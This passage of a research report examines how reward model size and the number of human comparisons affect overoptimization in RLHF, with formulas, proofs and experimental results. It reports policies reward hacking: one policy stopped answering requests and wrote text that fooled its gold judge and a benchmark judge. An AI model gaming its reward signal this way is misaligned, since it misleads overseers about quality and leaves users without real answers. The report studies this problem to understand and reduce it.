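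The reinforcement learning formula is also wrong at very low pressure. Its slope is infinite at zero pressure, and below 1 nat, where $\log d$ is negative, a larger $\beta$ raises the predicted reward. The experimenters warn that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed both problems, but that version extrapolated substantially worse to high pressure.

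### How the curve changes with size

As the proxies grew from 3M to 3B parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly under both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ changed smoothly with size too. In reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted all the sizes, which puts the whole effect of size into $\beta$. At a given distance, a larger proxy's advantage over a smaller one is then

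$$(\beta_{\text{small}} - \beta_{\text{large}})\, d \log d.$$

The advantage grows quickly with optimization pressure, because the factor $d \log d$ rises from 3.3 at $d = 3$ to 23 at $d = 10$. So when the labelers' rule is right, a more faithful copy of it helps most under heavy optimization. In the flattery example, a more faithful copy did more damage there because the rule was mistaken.

This is good evidence that size moves the peak outward, but much weaker evidence that the peak would ever disappear, since both formulas have a peak for any positive $\beta$. The logarithmic trend in $\beta$ doesn't settle whether the peak would disappear. It subtracts the same amount from $\beta$ for each tenfold increase in parameters, so if it continued, $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite size and the peak would vanish.

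But other trends fit the same range almost as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 0.40 for a 3M proxy and 0.25 for a 3B one. A logarithmic trend through these two points falls by 0.05 per tenfold increase in parameters and reaches zero at 300 trillion. A trend that multiplies $\beta$ by 0.855 per tenfold increase passes through the same points and stays within 0.01 of the logarithmic trend between them, but it gives 0.11 at 300 trillion parameters and never reaches zero. Whether these experiments imply that a big enough reward model has no peak therefore depends on the choice of curve.

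Limited data is another reason to doubt that $\beta$ would reach zero. All the models in the experiment share the GPT-3 architecture, so a 6B proxy could in principle represent the gold model exactly, leaving no capacity error. But it would still have only 90,000 comparisons to learn from, and many settings of its weights would fit those comparisons while scoring unusual responses differently. Finding the right setting would take luck or good extrapolation.

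Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the smooth fall in $\beta$ as a smooth gain in robustness to unfamiliar responses. In this report's terms, they think larger models handle a coverage gap better.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A 12M network may be too small to imitate a 6B one, which would be capacity error. Larger proxies also generally improved faster as comparisons were added, so part of the benefit of size may be that larger proxies learn more from the same labels. The experimenters suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their mix of size and data, and found weak evidence for it. If that were generally true, size and data would be interchangeable and a developer could judge a reward model by its test loss alone, but later experiments make that look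 doubtful.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also says that its synthetic setting may not carry over to real labels, for instance because reward models correlate with one another. A proxy that shares its architecture with the gold model may make similar mistakes, which the gold score wouldn't reveal. The paper adds that its policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that its formulas may break down once policies can.

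### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models in the 2022 experiment output a number. Many newer ones are generative: a language model reads two responses and writes which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested how the size of these reward models affects policies that learn to write short stories.

The gold judge is an open 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 pairs for training smaller judges, which ranged from 0.6B to 14B parameters. "Answer-Only" judges learned to give a verdict directly. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the gold judge's verdict.

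The policies, with 0.6B to 8B parameters, learned through online direct preference optimization (online DPO). In each round, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the update makes the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the experimenters converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means the gold judge should prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time.

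When Answer-Only judges were used to train a 4B policy, its peak gold rating was 1488 with the 4B judge, 1549 with the 8B judge and 1719 with the 14B judge. At these ratings, the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 79% of the time. A judge much larger than the policy can therefore be useful, and the ratings show no sign of leveling off at 14B.

Thinking judges also improved with size overall, but less regularly. The 8B judge produced a peak Elo of 1507 and the 14B judge 1451. That difference corresponds to a 58% win rate and could be chance, since the experimenters ran each setting once. A trend fitted to the average of each run's five best snapshots, across all sixteen combinations they compared, gives a gain of about 136 Elo points for each doubling in size of an Answer-Only judge and 116 for a Thinking judge.

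These ratings show how high each policy peaked, but they are much weaker evidence about whether larger judges prevent a later decline. Training lasted about 460 steps, and ratings were highest at step 460 with the 8B judges and at step 430 with the 14B Answer-Only judge, so nobody knows whether they would have fallen with further training. Overoptimization did occur elsewhere in the study. When a 4B Thinking judge trained a 4B policy, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate comparison and use a different scale from those above.) On average, the gold rating ended 60 points below its peak with Answer-Only judges and 130 points below with Thinking judges.

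### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than Answer-Only judges did, but they were mostly worse for training policies. Raychev and colleagues compared the two types at eight combinations of policy and judge size, and the Answer-Only judge produced the higher peak in seven. Its average lead was 126 points, and the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero in five of the eight combinations. These intervals only include uncertainty from the choice of comparisons used for the ratings. Variation between training runs would add more.

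A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy, even when comparing versions of the same judge. The experimenters saved a 4B Thinking judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

Part of the explanation may be where the judge makes its mistakes. In DPO, a wrong verdict pushes the policy in the wrong direction on that pair, and some pairs move the policy much more than others, so two judges with the same accuracy can have different effects. Accuracy on Reddit stories is also a poor guide to accuracy on the policy's own stories late in training. The experimenters suggest both explanations but measured neither.

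Slow learning could also explain a low peak in a short run, without any overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that, within a fixed training budget, a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The result also held in experiments with reward models of up to 8B parameters. But slow learning can't explain the 302-point fall in the 4B run, because the policy had done better earlier in that run.

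The comparison between the two types of judge is limited evidence. The judges differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. The gold judge is also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it and the Answer-Only judges may share preferences that real readers don't have. To check this, the experimenters had another learned judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two types of run. It preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), which is compatible with no difference. The evidence for the effect of judge size comes entirely from the gold judge, and no comparable check exists for it.

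With a 4B policy and a 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak shared the same opening line. Most people reading the stories together would notice this, but a gold judge that compares two at a time can rate each one highly without detecting that they are all alike.

### Other comparisons of size

Few other experiments vary the size of the reward model and measure overoptimization. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tabulates published trends with scale for several kinds of risk and lists only two results in which overoptimization decreased with size. One is the 2022 experiment. The other compares 1B and 6.9B models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The table does not include several relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026.

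Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, come closest to repeating the 2022 design with current models. Their gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scores answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B on about 164,000 of its scores, then used them to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps. When the judges gave a score directly, every policy ended up severely overoptimized, whatever the size of the judge. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in the gold score and raised its peak, and a KL penalty did not prevent the decline. This closely matches the 2022 result, and because the runs were long, it is the most direct evidence that even a 14B judge can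 be overoptimized.

In one part of the same experiment, using a larger judge seems to have removed the decline. Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason before scoring by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained with the 1.7B version of this judge still deteriorated, but with the 4B and 8B versions, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. When they read the best policy's outputs, however, they found that it had stopped answering the requests and was producing text that misled the gold judge into giving high scores. The text also misled GPT-4.1, a different model used as the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy outscored several much stronger systems in creative writing.

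The gold score therefore showed no overoptimization, even though the policy had become useless by any ordinary standard. This is the kind of manipulation that Gao's team thought might break their formulas. It also shows a limit of the whole method, because once a proxy imitates its gold model closely enough, the policy can exploit weaknesses that the two share, and the experiment counts this as success.

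Imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered more than agreeing with the gold judge on ordinary answers. A 4B reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 85.1 out of 100 for agreement, and the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9. Policies trained against the first judge followed the usual rise and fall. A 14B judge without reasoning reached 89.7 with the help of grading criteria written by the gold judge, and policies trained against it declined as well.

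A stronger judge can also greatly reduce overoptimization without being trained on gold labels. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of criteria that a model checks one at a time. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, and used a panel of three frontier models as the reference. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained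 with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

The strong checker made about one seventh as many of these errors as the weak checker, but the mix of errors was almost the same. For example, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. The two checkers differ in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

The boldest claim for larger reward models comes from image and video generation. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1B to 26B parameters and report in *RewardDance* that they have resolved the problem of reward hacking. When human evaluators rated how well images matched their prompts, one image generator scored 74.1 without a reward model, 74.9 with the 1B model and 84.8 with the 26B model.

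The evidence on reward hacking is much weaker. It is mainly that scores from the larger reward models still varied widely late in training, whereas scores from the smaller ones had converged. Convergence is a bad sign because it suggests that the policy has settled on one kind of high-scoring image, but scores that vary can still be wrong. To show that the decline had disappeared, Wu and colleagues would need human ratings at many points in a long run, and those ratings would have to cover more than how well the images match the prompt.

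Some increases in size helped even less. In *SoliReward* (2025), video reward models improved mostly between 1B and 8B parameters. Going from 8B to 14B added little, and on unfamiliar videos it narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad examples. *SoliReward* suggests that the 14B model was overfitting because it had more parameters than its training data could support. If so, a developer in that position needs more labels before a larger model can help.

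## How fast does the achievable reward grow with the number of comparisons?

When the labels are correct, more comparisons keep raising the best true reward that optimization can reach, but each gain takes many times more data than the last. The most detailed estimate is that the gain over the starting policy grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by about 41%. The evidence comes from simulated labelers and supports slow growth much better than this exact formula.

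### The 2022 data sweep

In the experiment that varied proxy size, Gao and colleagues also varied the number of gold-labeled comparisons. For reinforcement learning they used 12M-parameter proxies throughout, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization under both methods.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A proxy that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on held-out comparisons, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686.

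The experimenters found that the cause was too few labels rather than too few training steps. When they made four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, the loss fell only to 0.684 and the gold score after optimization did not change. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons takes just as many steps, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. The experimenters chose these amounts to lie on either side of the threshold, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be with larger data sets.

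The threshold may be specific to this setup. Larger proxies did not cross it with far fewer comparisons than small ones, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for data. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in their formulas changed smoothly with proxy size but less regularly with the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their results to predict how much ten times the data would help. A proxy's held-out loss isn't a dependable substitute, because there is only weak evidence that it predicts robustness.

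*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the data sweep with open models and deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had 44 million. The final gold score still improved with more data, both for the best of 12,500 responses and after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. So more data can help even when some labels are randomly wrong, but this experiment doesn't show how fast the reward grows either.

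### A model with a limit on data

Aouad and colleagues derived a rate for this growth from a simple model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant, so $p$ measures how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap. Labelers compare $M$ pairs, which are chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come later.

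The starting policy picks a relevant response without any information about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An optimized policy may use the labels in any way, provided that its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$. Its gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. When optimization pressure is low, the limit depends on $K$, and more labels don't raise it. Once the pressure is high enough that the limit depends on the number of labels instead, adding more pressure doesn't help.

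The proof treats the two terms separately. For the KL term, let $X$ be the chosen response's reward minus $\mu$. Under the starting policy, $X$ is normal with mean zero, so for any $t > 0$ the average of $e^{tX}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality limits how far a policy can shift any average by moving $K$ nats. The new average of a quantity $f$ is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. With $f = tX$, this gives

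$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data term, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to a new prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so picking one earns only $\mu$ on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, the amount by which the best compared and relevant response beats $\mu$ (or zero if none does).

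Since $e^{tZ}$ is either 1 or the largest of the terms $e^{tX_i}$ for these responses, it is at most 1 plus their sum. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The average of $tZ$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $e^{tZ}$, so

$$t\,\mathbb{E}Z \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ completes the proof.

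In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) had already proved the KL term in a more general form, for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Mroueh adds that a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

In general, though, $\sqrt{K}$ is only an upper limit, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ gains exactly $\lambda$ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the new policy to the old and one from the old to the new. If rewards are normally distributed, each divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and a policy with perfect information reaches the limit. If rewards have a maximum, as when an answer is either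 right or wrong, the gain has to level off.

### Whether labels can deliver that much

An upper limit would mean little if no data set came near it, so Aouad and colleagues also construct one that does. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. A million comparisons cover 1,414 responses this way and reveal their complete order. For each prompt, the policy draws up to $e^K$ of the relevant ranked responses at random and picks the best. When $K$ and $p\sqrt{M}$ are both large, the gain is close to

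$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so for large $M$ this is at most a factor of about 1.41 below the upper limit. Both grow like $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The same growth rate holds if labelers make random mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. The policy then ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and with enough opponents the mistakes average out. But the proof makes a very generous allowance for noise. When the noise scale $\beta$ equals $\sigma$, this allowance stays above one standard deviation of reward until there are around $10^{70}$ comparisons. For data sets of realistic size, only experiments support the claim that noise does not change the growth rate.

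In this model, extra optimization against the proxy brings no benefit, but it also does no harm on average. The proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so any gain on the proxy is, on average, an equal gain in gold reward. The model therefore bounds the gold reward achievable with a given amount of data, but it doesn't explain why gold reward declines when policies are optimized against real proxies.

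Aouad and colleagues nevertheless draw from it the practical advice to let $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. If $K$ grows more slowly, the policy doesn't use all the information in the labels. If it grows faster, the labels can't reliably guide the extra optimization, and a real proxy is at risk of being overoptimized.

Under this advice, ten times the comparisons justify ten times the samples in best-of-n, because the KL divergence there is roughly $\log n - 1$. The advice is much more restrictive for reinforcement learning. In Gao's unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so squaring the number of comparisons would justify only about 41% more steps.

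Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn that the shortfall in gold reward from optimizing a proxy instead grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as the KL penalty gets weaker. A developer who wants to optimize harder therefore needs a more accurate proxy, but their result doesn't establish how many labels that takes.

### What another comparison buys

Squaring the number of comparisons $M$ doubles $\log M$, so it multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 41%. Increasing it by another 41% would take a trillion comparisons.

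The figure omits $p$ and the small constants in the bound. The table gives the full data limit, in standard deviations of gold reward.

| Comparisons M | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 4.45 |

With full overlap, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by 38%. With 1% overlap, the same increase raises it by 80%. The gain is larger because only about 20 of the responses in the smaller data set are relevant to any given prompt.

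The bound implies that, with full overlap, a gain of four standard deviations requires at least 1,500 comparisons, a gain of five requires at least 134,000, and a gain of six requires at least 33 million.

With correct labels and normally distributed rewards, any gain is achievable with enough comparisons, and the pressure that the labels can support also grows without bound. This is a version of claim (b), that the peak recedes, but it recedes far too slowly to resemble the ordinary cure for overfitting. In the thermometer example, taking a hundred measurements at each time instead of one cut the expected squared error to a hundredth. Here, a hundred times the data raises the limit from 3.90 to 4.94.

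### The test with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a public 70B reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 user prompts from a chatbot comparison site and had a 4B model write 600 responses to each. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which the gold model labeled. The data sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

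They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they took the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$, computed its average gold score at many values of $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 8 nats at the largest $n$, though Mroueh shows that the formula is in general an upper bound. They also tried an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same responses by their proxy scores.

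The recorded peaks kept rising with more data. The predicted curve, $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, fitted to ten proxies for each combination of proxy size, label noise and method, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels were exact. Curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the 0.6B proxies under best-of-n, they explained 57% and 80% of the variation, compared with 99% for the predicted curve.

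The fit also gives a reason to doubt that Gao's threshold is general. About three of the ten 0.6B proxies were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the same smooth curve fits them too. Newer language models may need fewer labels to begin learning what the gold model prefers.

A second set of runs drew each label at random, with odds set by the gold model's scores. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies still followed the predicted curve, which explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This test was easier than the 33.6% figure may suggest, because Bradley–Terry noise mostly reverses labels on nearly equal responses. Those errors mislead a proxy much less than a wrong label on a good response and a terrible one. The published tests include no noisy runs with the 4B proxy.

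### How firmly the tests support the formula

The data don't always distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. At 0.6B the two fit equally well by the statistical tests, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better for the 1.7B and 4B proxies trained on exact labels.

This ambiguity is unsurprising because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ curves agree at both ends of that range, they never differ within it by more than about 4% of the total rise. They also separate slowly beyond it. For the next thousandfold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts a further rise 85% as large as the one already observed, and $\log M$ predicts one 111% as large, so returns fall steeply in both cases.

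The constant $a$ in the fitted curve matters more for the 41% figure. Squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the gain by 1.41 only if the curve starts from zero, as the theoretical curve does. With a hypothetical $a = -2b$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply the gain by 2.7. So the experiment supports the shape of the curve, but it doesn't by itself support the claim that a thousandfold increase in data adds only 41% to the gain.

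The fits also describe how high the gold score peaks but not where, so they don't test the advice to let $K$ grow like $\log M$. They could be good even if the gold score fell sharply after its peak for every proxy. If the gold score was still rising at 8,192 samples for some proxies, their recorded peaks are too low.

The experiment also differs from the derivation in a more basic way. In the theory, labels help only by identifying good responses among those that labelers have compared. In the experiment, all the test prompts and their responses were new, so the proxies had to generalize from the old responses. If the theory is read literally, labels could have produced almost no gain there. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for generalization between prompts, but their model doesn't explain how that generalization happens, and they don't measure $p$. The close fit is therefore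 better evidence for the curve than for their explanation of it.

The theoretical limit need not hold if responses share features. In the flattery example with labelers who were right, the reward depended only on quality and flattery, so each label helped the proxy learn how much those two features counted in every response. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised the gain at any given pressure by 35%, to 95% of what unlimited labels could give. After that, only more pressure could raise the gain much. That example leaves out the coverage gap, so a real reward model probably falls between the two cases, generalizing well to familiar kinds of response and poorly to strange ones.

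The normal distribution is another idealization. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four of the test prompts, and all four distributions had a shorter upper tail than lower tail. Very good responses were rarer than the theory assumes, so the returns to selection should fall faster.

They also trained no policy, used no human labels, and fixed the pairs in advance. Both of their methods only choose among responses the starting model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce responses that model would almost never write.

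### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Fixing the pairs in advance wastes many labels. Finding the best of 1,000 responses takes 499,500 comparisons if every pair is compared, but only 999 in a knockout tournament, where each comparison eliminates one response and later pairs depend on earlier results. Choosing pairs this way doesn't change the overall growth rate in the theoretical model, since $M$ comparisons still involve at most $2M$ responses, but it can bring the gain close to the upper limit with far fewer labels.

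*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured a large saving of this kind with language models. The researchers trained 9B Gemma policies on choices from a simulated labeler, a much larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. Their standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Their adaptive method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. For each prompt, it drew sixteen responses from the current policy and asked the labeler to choose between the two that 100 small reward predictors disagreed about most.

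The adaptive method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the standard method's result with 200,000. Part of the improvement comes from asking more informative questions, and part comes from asking about responses that the improved policy now writes, which also narrows the coverage gap.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million adaptive labels would match a billion standard ones. This projection extrapolates the standard method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they collected.

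Their curve also bears on the shape of the returns. They fitted the policy's win rate $w$ against the starting model after $n$ choices as

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The win rate can't exceed 1, so it has to flatten even if the underlying reward keeps rising. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a uniform reward advantage over the starting model equals $\log\big(w/(1-w)\big)$, and with this curve it grows roughly like $b\log n$. That is closer to the plain logarithm than to its square root. Real advantages differ between prompts, so the conversion is only approximate. But it suggests that adaptive collection makes each label worth more while leaving the developer on a curve where every further step up in reward multiplies the number of labels needed.

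## How much does each additional human label improve a reward model?

In the best-measured case, each doubling of the human labels adds about one percentage point to a reward model's accuracy, so each further point requires nearly doubling the total. Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the labeler's choice higher. Disagreement among labelers keeps accuracy well below 100%. Careful labels can improve the model far more than hasty ones. A one-point gain can still matter a great deal if the improvement is on the responses that optimization selects.

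### Accuracy gained per doubling

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

If accuracy rises by 1.1 points per doubling, then one more label on top of $M$ existing ones adds about

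$$\frac{1.1}{M \ln 2} \approx \frac{1.6}{M} \text{ points}.$$

A thousand extra labels add 0.19 points to a data set of 8,000, but only 0.025 points to one of 64,000. Gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many labels, or 1.5 million in all. A model seven times as large would gain the same five points from the existing labels. Both figures assume that the trends continue, and the data trend rests on only three doublings. (The best gold reward in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues grew with the square root of $\log M$, which is slower still.)

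Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same general shape with about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot replies and models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and model size. They call these trends rough. The curves were less regular when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed than when either kind was used alone.

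In *WorldPM*, a more recent comparison, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 7B models on three public preference data sets and tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. After an adjustment for length and formatting, accuracy was 63.3% with 7,000 comparisons, 63.2% with 100,000 and 66.2% with 800,000. Models of 72B scored 1.4 to 2 points higher on the same data. The three data sets differ in origin as well as size, so these results don't isolate the effect of size, but accuracy was only about 3 points higher with roughly a hundred times more data.

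How the labels are spread across prompts also matters. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) labeled up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 math questions. For the same total number of labeled solutions, reward models learned more when the solutions covered more questions. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

Hou and colleagues also trained policies against a 9B and a 32B reward model that had learned from the same data. Training against the 32B model gave better results on reasoning tasks, raising the score on one math benchmark from 51.4% to 53.5%. But the 9B model gave the better policy on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general answer quality. They suggest that the 32B model had overfitted noise in the preference labels, but they didn't test this explanation.

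### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that on every pair a fraction $p$ of labelers would choose the more popular response. A perfect model always predicts the popular choice, so it agrees with a randomly chosen labeler with probability $p$. Two random labelers agree if both make the popular choice or both make the other one, so their agreement rate is $A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving for $p$ gives the ceiling:

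$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another on 73% of pairs, so $2A - 1$ is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and the ceiling is 84%. The 73% has a standard error of 4 points, and that alone could put the ceiling anywhere from 81% to 87%.

*TripScore* (2025) applies a version of this calculation to judgments of travel plans and uses it to correct a model's raw score for labeler noise. With two possible verdicts, a model that picks the popular response with probability $m$ agrees with a single labeler at the rate $mp + (1-m)(1-p)$. If the ceiling $p$ is 84%, a reward model with 75% raw accuracy picks the popular response in about 87% of pairs.

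The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and the answer changes a lot if they aren't. Suppose labelers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two labelers still agree 73% of the time, because they agree by chance on half of the evenly split pairs. But even a perfect model can now match a labeler only 73% of the time, because it can do no better than chance on those pairs.

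These two cases are the extremes. Let $d = 2p - 1$ be the more popular response's lead on a pair. Then the agreement rate is $(1 + \text{average of } d^2)/2$ and the ceiling is $(1 + \text{average of } d)/2$. Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of $d^2$ and at most the square root of that average.

| Two labelers agree on | Ceiling if labelers are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
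|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 67% | 67% | 79% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A reward model with 73% accuracy could thus be at the ceiling or 11 points below it. A developer can't tell which from the agreement rate alone, but could by collecting several labels on each test pair. Stiennon and colleagues report that their 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost matching the 66.9% at which labelers agreed with each other. The model therefore predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler does, but it could still be as much as 12 points below the ceiling.

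Small panels can also make agreement look higher than it is. *TASTE* (2026), a data set of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, has five raters for each pair, and on average 74.1% of them side with the panel's majority. *TASTE* presents this figure as one natural ceiling for a model. But raters choosing at random would average 69% on the same measure, because at least three of any five must agree.

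### Noise averages out, taste doesn't

The ceiling formula does not distinguish between two causes of disagreement, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models separately. Each labeler $i$ has a personal utility $u_i$ for each response, and each choice adds new random noise to it. If each labeler judged the same pair many times, the noise would average out, but the differences between labelers' utilities would remain.

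A reward model would learn the same thing from two hypothetical groups of labelers. In the first, 60% of labelers always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. In the second, everyone slightly prefers short answers and picks them 60% of the time. In both groups, two labelers agree on 52% of pairs and the accuracy ceiling is 60%. Optimizing for short answers suits everyone in the second group but fails 40% of the first, however many labels the developer adds. To tell the groups apart, a developer would have to show labelers the same pair twice. Labelers in the first group would always repeat their choice, while those in the second would do so 52% of the time.

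More data can overcome purely random labeling errors. If labelers flip a random fraction $\epsilon$ of their choices, the better response's lead is multiplied by $1 - 2\epsilon$, and detecting this smaller lead takes about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is four times as many if they flip a quarter of the labels and 25 times as many if they flip 40%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that when good and bad responses are well separated, the error can stay close to zero at any flip rate below a limit that approaches one half as the data grow. They also cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public data set from Bai and colleagues' project, are noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping 30% of the labels in existing data sets had no significant effect on reward-model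 accuracy.

Labelers probably err most often when two responses are close in quality, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes in its simulations. These mistakes become more common as policies improve and produce fewer bad responses.

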